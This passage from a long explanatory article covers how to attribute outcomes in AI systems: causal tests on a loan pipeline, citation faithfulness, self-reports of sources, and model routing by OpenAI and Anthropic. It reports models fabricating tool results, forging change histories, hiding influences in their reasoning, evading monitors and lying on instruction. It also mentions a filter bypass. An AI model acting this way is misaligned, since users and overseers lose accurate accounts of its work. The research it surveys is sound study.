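All these calculations require the engineer to choose what the component would have done instead, and the result can depend on that choice. For the applicant with a clean file and a score of 631, lowering the cutoff from 640 to 620 would reverse the denial, but lowering it to 635 would not.

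FunnelAudit mainly tested switching routes off, which can't add a missing film or alter the ranking model. As a result, 90–98% of the missing items stayed missing under every permitted combination of changes. Li and colleagues caution that these absences may still have causes outside the audit. Every item that did appear had a responsible component, but this was guaranteed because switching off all the routes empties the list.

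*CausalFlow* (2026) finds faulty steps in an AI agent's work by having a language model propose several corrections to a step. The step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Trying more corrections can add responsible steps but never remove one, so an auditor with the resources to try more may blame more of the system.

The comparison group matters in the same way when a method explains a prediction by its inputs. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) examines a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. When the comparison group was the general population, his age and sex contributed heavily to the estimate. When it was other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more. Each explanation is correct for its own comparison group.

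Li and colleagues therefore write the alternatives into an "accountability contract" before the audit begins, along with the disputed event, the components and their owners, and the steps to rerun. The reviewing body still has to choose the alternatives, but others can see its choice. A disclosure should also state the alternative, as in "the score made the difference, compared with an applicant at the cutoff".

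The loan formula assumes that the human reviewer would have confirmed the denial whichever component proposed it. If the reviewer would have overturned a denial based on the score alone, then switching off the rule would have led to a loan, so the rule passes the but-for test after all.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) studies this problem in a simulated case of sepsis, where an AI and a clinician take turns choosing treatments. It traces the effect of changing an early treatment by comparing versions of the case in which the later decision-makers repeat their actual choices with versions in which they react to the change. A lender can't observe how its human reviewer would have reacted to a change, so it would have to estimate the reaction from similar cases.

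### The cost of an exact answer

Nine components that can each be on or off have 512 (2⁹) possible configurations, and a tenth brings the number to 1,024. Li and colleagues could run them all, but with 20 components a single request would need more than a million replays, and with 30 it would need more than a billion.

A partial search takes less computation but can miss many responsible pairs. Testing only contingencies of up to two changes found 2–39% of these pairs, while testing 128 random contingencies found 71–94%. The random search probably found more because a random choice switches off about half the other components and so removes more of the backup. Any contingency that a partial search finds is genuine, but it may not be the smallest, in which case the computed degree is too low. If the search finds none, the component may still be responsible.

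If a system has few components, every combination can be tested without shortcuts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On a question-answering test, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177, while planning had a value of −0.029, so it reduced accuracy on average. On a set of mathematics problems, all five additions together scored 24%, against 43% for the best combination of three. An operator can use these averages to decide which component to remove, but not to identify the component behind a particular answer.

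### Components that vary from run to run

Replay is less conclusive when a component can respond differently to the same input. An engineer should replay the original case before changing anything, because a replay that can't reproduce the recorded outcome is unreliable for testing alternatives.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs of an AI agent in a simulated set of apps and reran the agent's recorded code without calling the language model again. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. Most of the mismatches were minor, and 66 runs matched if the printed text was ignored. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number of full matches to 68.

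A more troubling result was that two replays of the same run passed every check even though their random-number generators were at different points. Both replays then received the same password-reset request and gave the same visible response, but they stored different data. Two copies of a system can therefore look identical until an engineer changes something.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language models add variation of their own, even at a "temperature" of 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the main reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. The lab fixed this for one model and got 1,000 identical runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. A newer approach enforces repeatability only for the requests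 that need it, which could suit a lender that wants to replay its credit decisions but not its customer chats.

If a system can't be rerun with exactly the same result, an engineer has to replay the case many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make a step seem to matter even if it had no influence. Suppose one language model summarises a loan application and another then decides it. Rerunning the summary also reruns the decision, and the second model may approve the loan purely by chance. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which rerunning still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

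Shah also estimates Shapley values from random samples of the orders in which steps can be added. In an artificial test where a failure required two steps to go wrong together, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. The estimates totaled 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. Examining one step at a time overstated the combined effect.

Sometimes even unlimited data can't settle an individual case. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) turns the but-for test into a "probability of necessity", which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both did occur. Suppose a language model makes the final decision on 100 comparable applicants, and would refuse 90 of them if the bankruptcy rule fired and 30 if it didn't.

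At most 30 of the 90 would have been refused anyway, so the rule made the difference for at least 60 of them, or 67%. Without the rule, 70 applicants would have been approved, so the rule made the difference for at most 70 of the 90, or 78%. For any one refused applicant, the lender can truthfully say there is a 67% to 78% chance that the rule made the difference. It can't be more exact unless it can repeat the same random choices with the rule switched off.

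### Passing credit through a chain of models

Replay also requires access to every component, which a bank may not have if it buys scores from other companies. Chen and colleagues designed G-DeepSHAP for this situation. Each company explains its own model and passes the result back to the company before it in the chain, so none has to reveal its model to the others.

Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant's risk 0.30 above that of a comparison applicant. The bank attributes 0.20 of the difference to a credit score and 0.10 to a fraud score, and sends each figure to the company that produced that score. The credit agency finds that its score was 40 points lower than the comparison applicant's. A late payment accounts for 30 of those points and high balances for 10. The agency divides the 0.20 in the same proportions, giving 0.15 to the late payment and 0.05 to the balances. The shares at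 every stage add up to the original 0.30.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on home-equity loan data with a simulated bank, credit agency and fraud-scoring company. An explanation of the bank's model alone showed only that the two purchased scores were important. Passing the credit back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. G-DeepSHAP's results were competitive with those of the best methods that need access to every model, and it was several orders of magnitude faster.

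The companies must all cooperate and use the same comparison applicants. The shares only approximate Shapley values unless every model in the chain is linear. Chen and colleagues consider the method better suited to finding bugs than to high-stakes decisions, though they see few alternatives when the models are proprietary.

The shares account for the applicant's distance from the comparison group, but a denial depends on which side of the cutoff the applicant fell, so the shares also don't directly explain the denial. An applicant who missed the cutoff by nine points could receive a long list of correct contributions without learning that removing any one of several would have reversed the decision.

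## Retrieved documents or the model's own memory

In the last step of the loan system, a language model drafts the denial letter and cites passages from the lender's policy. Suppose the letter says, "We do not lend within seven years of a bankruptcy [2]," and passage 2 contains that rule. The model may have taken the seven-year figure from the passage, or it may have produced the figure from parametric memory and then cited whichever passage fitted best. The second is possible because its training text probably included many similar rules.

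The applicant gets the same letter whether the model draws on the retrieved passage or its own memory. But if the lender shortens the period from seven years to five, a model that draws on the passage will write five in new letters, while one that draws on memory may still write seven and cite passage 2.

### How an answer gets its citation

The retriever often supplies about five short passages. The software numbers them and sends them to the model with an instruction to cite them. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It predicts a marker such as "[2]" the same way as the rest of the sentence, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the marker refers to the passage that shaped the answer.

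Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. A correct but unfaithful citation still helps a reader check a fact, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which component the fact came from.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, cite a document. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured the change in the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence.

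The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was worded identically in both runs, but copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations apparently encoded whether the name also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than would be expected if the model cited a document because it had used it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on a shallow match between names. They traced this mechanism in only one model, on single-fact questions.

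If a shallow match can trigger a citation, adding a few words to a passage should be able to change which passage a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had models answer questions from five passages, copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

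The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers showed no improvement. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan also show that such a test can easily mislead. In one variant, they pasted the words into a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence, and 79–90% of the new answers cited it. Without the pasted words the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages the model already cited, so the 79–90% figure is not evidence that the pasted words attracted citations.

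The main result is solid evidence that citations follow wording. It is weaker evidence of where the answers came from, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times.

### Changing the fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues test the origin of the answer directly:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
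3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count the claim as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

The procedure also excludes any case where the value appears in the question, because the model could copy it from there. The procedure is a but-for test applied to one fact in the documents.

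When the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited passages 1 and 2. When they gave 1967 as the first iPhone's release year, the same model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, which is wrong but faithfully cited.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B, with 800 questions for each model. The "8B" means that the model has 8 billion parameters.

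| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. A citation therefore gives a reader almost no information about whether the model relied on its memory or the passages. The citations on the memory claims were all wrong, because the test had removed the original value from every passage.

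The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2–5 years, 8.2% at the default of 18–40 years, and 16.3% at 120–200 years. It is reasonable for a model not to date the iPhone to the nineteenth century, so the test partly measures what Abbas and colleagues call resistance to contradicting evidence. The rate for the smallest change is probably the best guide to ordinary use.

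The largest Qwen model sometimes flagged the edit. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates in the passages seemed too high. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the planted value, disputed it, and also gave the value from memory. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

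An earlier version of the test produced higher rates because of an editing mistake. The editing changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as memory. People who judged 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of the labels, 15 of them because of this mistake. Correcting it cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

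Before the correction, the rates clustered between 12% and 22% across models and question sets, and Abbas and colleagues first took this to be a stable finding. A lender that runs the test on its own letters should therefore check for the old value in everything the model can read, including headings, file names and the system prompt.

The lender could run the test without access to the model's internals, by editing the passages and asking again. But the test works only on answers that contain a number that also appears in the passages. About 70% of answers in the main question set did, compared with 16.5% and 21.8% in two others. The models tested are also far smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants, so the lender would have to measure its own rate.

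### Checking the citation against the claim

The usual automatic check on a citation uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another. Abbas and colleagues tested four of these checkers and scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen claim from the model's memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. The average across all models and checkers was 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

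In ordinary use, this kind of check fails because a correct but unfaithful citation does support its claim. The failure on the edited passages is more surprising, because those passages contradicted the memory claims that cited them. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 cited memory claims had its value in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages. The checker still gave the memory claims a slightly higher average score for support.

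A checker that compared the numbers would have caught these cases. It would still miss a claim from memory that agrees with the passage, as in the seven-year letter before the policy changes.

### Removing sentences with ContextCite

Another approach is to remove parts of the documents and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which looks only for text that supports the answer. If a model misreads a sentence in the lender's policy and misstates the rule, nothing in the policy supports the answer, but ContextCite could still find that sentence.

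The method splits the documents into sentences, removes a random selection, and computes how probable the original answer would be with the remaining text. After doing this many times, it fits a simple formula:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + wd·vd
```

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and v1 is 1 if the first sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed. The constant b is the value of the left side when every sentence is removed. The weight w1 is the first sentence's score. If removing that sentence alone lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side falls from about 2.2 to 0, so w1 is about 2.2. The formula uses a logarithm because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to model as a sum.

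The fit pushes most weights to zero because a few sentences usually account for an answer. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. An operator has to repeat the process for each new answer, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced a faster method.

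When a model answers from memory, ContextCite should give every sentence a low weight, but overlapping sources can also produce low weights. The same problem arose when the bankruptcy rule and the low score were each enough for a denial. If three passages state the seven-year rule, removing one changes little. If the model can also produce the rule from memory, removing all three may not change much either, even if the model did read it from the passages.

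Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite with 64 removals per claim on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.507 at separating memory claims from the rest, no better than guessing. They also compared ten other measures on the same claims, and the results depended mostly on what each measured.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's prediction of the disputed value when the passages are removed (two methods) | 0.79 |
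| The same kind of change over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages (four methods) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Support for the claim, or the model's preference between memory and passages (two methods) | 0.46–0.51 |

The best two methods examine only the token for the disputed number. If the model would have predicted "seven" confidently without the policy, the number is more likely to have come from memory. In deployment, the disputed number wouldn't be identified in advance. When Abbas and colleagues had the detector scan every number in an answer, the score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

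Even the best signal shows what the model could have said without the documents, not which source it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without passages for 220 of the claims, but when the passages changed, its answers followed them in 191 of those cases and its memory in only 29.

### The attribution blind spot

A substitution test makes the retrieved documents conflict with the model's memory to see which one the model follows. Most retrieved documents don't conflict with its memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in its title for cases where both sources lead to the same text, so nobody can tell from the output which one the model used.

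Yu and colleagues ran nine models with and without a passage, measured how the internal state differed, and used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55–0.60 for measures based on the probability of the text. They state that this does not show where any individual answer came from, since a model can have trained on a document and still use the copy it is given.

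The signal may not have reflected training. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, so the two groups could differ in other ways. In October 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues published a second paper under the same main title, using five Pythia models whose training order was known. They compared text from before and after a fixed point in training, and the main version of the signal scored 0.505–0.510. These models were smaller than the original nine, so the result does not rule out a signal in other models, but it leaves little reason to treat the earlier scores as evidence of training exposure.

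The second paper did better at predicting which source a model would follow in an open conflict. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the size of the change in internal state predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.960 on 112 cases, compared with 0.868 for ContextCite. ContextCite probably does much better here than in Abbas and colleagues' test because each case sets one passage against an answer the model had already given without it. Abbas and colleagues' test used five passages, and several may repeat the same fact.

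How often the model answered from memory rather than the documents also varied widely with the material. Llama did so in 37 of 120 conflicts in one set and in 43 of 779 in another, so there seems to be no single rate for a model.

Yu and colleagues also point out that a model's answer can change to match an edited passage without showing where the original answer came from. If the lender changes seven to five in the policy and the letter changes too, the lender learns that the model follows the policy when the policy and its memory disagree. The model may still have produced "seven" from memory the first time.

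### When most flags are wrong

An operator might still want to warn readers about claims that probably came from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, and a detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 25% of the other 920.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| From the passages | 230 | 690 | 920 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags, about one in five, are correct. The detector is much better than guessing, but claims from the passages are so common that its false alarms far outnumber its correct flags.

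Whether such flags are worth having depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging helps only when the share of correct flags is greater than:

```
1 / (1 + c)
```

If wrongly flagging a claim as coming from memory is as bad as missing one that does, at least half the flags must be right for a detector to be worth using. Only 45% were right for the best detector in Abbas and colleagues' comparison, so flagging made the system's statements about its sources less accurate overall. If a missed memory claim is five times as bad as a false flag, only about 17% of the flags must be right, and even the detector in the table would be worth using.

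That might justify a note for a clerk to check a number against the policy, but it would not justify telling an applicant that a sentence came from the model's memory, because four in five such statements would be false.

### Asking the model for its source

Asking the model where its answer came from would take much less effort. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines a model's reply to that question. They gave four models with 7–32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each answer, they asked the model whether the source was "context" or "knowledge".

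A language model caches intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model answered but before the question about the answer's source, so they could change the information available to the model without changing the conversation's text.

They first removed or replaced the document's part of the cache. This should have changed the reply if the model produced it by rereading the document and comparing it with the answer. The reply never changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document.

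Next, they took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". In one, the document said that Paris is the capital of France, and the model reported "context". In the other, the document was about snow, and the model reported "knowledge". When they copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other, the model's report changed every time to match the run the results came from, even though the document stayed the same.

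The reply therefore depends on information left over from producing the answer and is more than a guess from the wording. In the two smaller models, shifting the stored results in a particular direction also reversed 98.9–100% of replies, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Making the same shift while the model was still answering switched 51–71% of answers from the document to memory and 73–85% from memory to the document.

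None of this shows that the replies are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected reply before any editing, so their success rates don't measure how often the reply is right. The expected reply also depended only on the type of document. A model that saw "The capital of France is Paris" was supposed to say "context", even though it could have answered from memory.

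They leave open whether the stored information means that a relevant document was available or that the model used it. This difference is critical for disclosure. In the seven-year letter, a relevant passage is always available, so a reply that tracks availability would be "context" no matter how the model got the number. Anyone who can edit the cache could also change the reply without changing the answer.

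### Tools that never ran

Models also report on actions, such as looking up a balance or running a test. These reports are easier to check than reports about memory because the software can record whether the action took place.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Depending on the model, agents reported results without executing any tool in 0–42.5% of runs. The surrounding software caused much of this. It ended a run as soon as it found a final answer, so if a model wrote a tool call and an answer together, the call never ran and the software returned the invented answer. In a sample graded by hand, people accepted eight such answers as correct.

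Even when a tool runs, it may return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that always failed. In 14.1% of responses, the model invented a value, passed on unusable content as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened under the same instructions when the tool returned an explicit error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value redacted.

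Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87%. An operator can also fix much of the problem by making the tool return an error whenever the value is missing.

Newer models give fewer deceptive responses, but they still give some. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of tests with broken browsing tools, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In tests where the user asked about a missing image, the rates were 87% and 9%. In a sample representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

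Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an account of Anthropic's system card by the consultancy Digital Applied.

The remaining errors can be hard to spot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results but made up a description of what one of the scripts did, in the same confident tone. It admitted the fabrication only after the researcher challenged inconsistencies and checked the source documents.

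A model can even fabricate the evidence someone would use to check it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, lists 86 cases of unsupported claims about actions and 53 of forged evidence, including a false history of code changes that shifted the blame for a crash. The software that runs the tools therefore has to write the log, and the model must not be able to write to it.

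### Names and reasons

A model's statement about its own identity cannot replace a recorded version number. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, and the models that claimed another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This is probably because training data contains a lot of text written by or about those companies' models.

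Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem to be better at this. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them were told that they were a different model. They still named the correct family in all but six of 320 trials, but they never named the exact model. An investigator usually needs the exact version, and asking the model would be even less reliable in a service such as ChatGPT, which can switch models between messages.

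A model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer, although it looks like a more promising source because it seems to show how the model reached that answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7–89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier studies found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. If a stray remark in an applicant's file swayed the lender's model, the written reasoning might list only respectable grounds for refusal.

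More capable models will not necessarily be more open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is better evidence of Astra's abilities than of its usual behavior.

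The operator writes the system prompt, so a lender could also tell its model to attribute every refusal to the written policy. An applicant who questioned the model would have no way to detect the instruction. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complied with system prompts that instructed it to assert claims it knew to be false.

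## Routers, safety filters and fallback models

A model can misidentify itself, but the software that passes requests to it can record which model answered. Since September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each switched models or planned to weaken answers without telling the user. Both have since made at least some of these interventions visible.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone selected Claude Fable 5 in Claude's app in June 2026 and asked, "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" Before the answer appeared, the request went through a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that looks for risky content.

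| Component | What it did | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Flagged the question as biology | Nothing |
| Router | Redirected the question to Claude Opus 4.8 | A notice that the model had switched |
| Requested model, Fable 5 | Wrote nothing | Its name, in the menu where the user had chosen it |
| Fallback model, Opus 4.8 | Handled the question in Fable 5's place | Its name, as the model that handled the question |

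In this case, the user could tell which model had taken over because the app showed a notice and named the model. Without that information, the same four components would have produced an answer that looked like an ordinary one from Fable 5.

The classifier may also react to text the user didn't type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. If an attached file triggered the switch, rewording the question may not prevent another one.

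Under the but-for test, the classifier caused Opus 4.8 to answer instead of Fable 5. The switch may not have changed the advice, since Fable 5 might have written much the same thing. Nobody can tell from the record, because Fable 5 never produced an answer to compare.

### ChatGPT, September 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router that moved individual ChatGPT messages to a stricter model. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router switched models when a conversation turned to "sensitive or emotional topics". OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for people in acute distress.

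ChatGPT displayed no notice of the switch. Turley said users could ask the model, but they would first have to suspect a switch, and the reply might be wrong. The router chose a model for each message, so consecutive replies could come from different models. A user who noticed a change of tone couldn't easily tell a switch from ordinary variation.

Users themselves identified a model named "gpt-5-chat-safety" and a second, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to handle requests for something potentially illegal. One user's technical review found that harmless personal messages and questions about the assistant's own persona often went to the stricter model. Critics found the practice patronising and complained that OpenAI had failed to distinguish clearly between protecting children and restricting everyone.

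### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI was more open about its next router. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, published on 5 February 2026, announced a new coding model and warned that OpenAI might automatically route some requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. The announcement told programmers that rerouting was possible, but not whether any of their own requests had been rerouted.

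A week later, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different to use. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 in the response's model field. OpenAI's servers had reported the switch correctly all along, but in a place where few users would look.

OpenAI soon said it planned to add more visible notices of model switches to every version of Codex, according to a post quoting the company in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. On 17 February, a change to *codex-protocol*, part of the tool's source code, added a "model/rerouted" notification that other programs could display. According to the change's description, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, the developers kept the notification general so that it could also cover switches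 made for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April users could see a switch in a notice as well as in the model field.

The notices matter because the filter makes many mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous it is. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version.

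| | Share of high-risk items caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the flags in this test were false alarms. The rate in everyday use may be quite different, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test. But the company acknowledges accepting more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. Vaughan collected complaints from programmers who had triggered the filter while working on login systems, cookies and, in one case, the layout of a user interface. Without a notice, a programmer in that position would probably blame the model, or their own instructions, for the worse results.

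OpenAI can also reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags. The deciding component is then a rule about the account's history, so rewording a request won't restore the model the user chose. A notice that mentions only "this request" would lead the user to try rewording it.

The official remedy was to verify one's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered this to security professionals and warned that the filters might affect legitimate work during calibration. But a comment in the Hacker News thread reports that the rerouting came back even after verification.

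### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. For requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), the app switched to Opus 4.8 and told the user. The 319-page system card described a different safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

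Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage the next day. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would limit the quality of its help by one of several methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the instructions that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes.
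- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour, and leaves the rest alone.

With any of these methods, a label naming only the serving model, "Fable 5", would have been accurate but would have misled the user. The requested model would have written the answer, but a safeguard that the label didn't mention would have made it worse.

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted them because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break those terms would gain the most.

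Anthropic hid the safeguard mainly to release it sooner, according to a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

Notices could plausibly help attackers probe a filter, because an attacker who sees one knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. In OpenAI's tests of its Codex monitor, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed about ten hours to develop a single-message attack that got past the safeguards on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed. But OpenAI didn't test a hidden filter for comparison,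 so the result doesn't show how much secrecy would have helped.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply that a few customers would be heavily affected. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, so the share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

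#### The critics' case

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the fullest case against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests openly, even if the filters were irritating. But he objected that a model that becomes less capable without notice misleads its user, and said he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own research. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used the same kind of visible classifier for AI development. The exception looked to him like an attempt to protect the company's lead.

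*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

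Lambert's point about trust is the strongest of these, because it holds even if the safeguard affects only 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a model can't tell whether the safeguard affected it, and so has reason to suspect every poor answer in the field, including those the safeguard never touched.

#### The reversal

Within two days, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The system card's changelog for 11 June records the change. The current card no longer contains the original description, so readers have to rely on copies such as Willison's and Lambert's.

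Anthropic told Goldman that the change might lead to more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. That fits its original argument, since a filter that people can probe needs a wider margin around the content it is meant to catch. The restriction itself stayed in place. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category, and Lambert wrote that the change addressed a key concern without fully restoring trust.

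### Anthropic's response format, field by field

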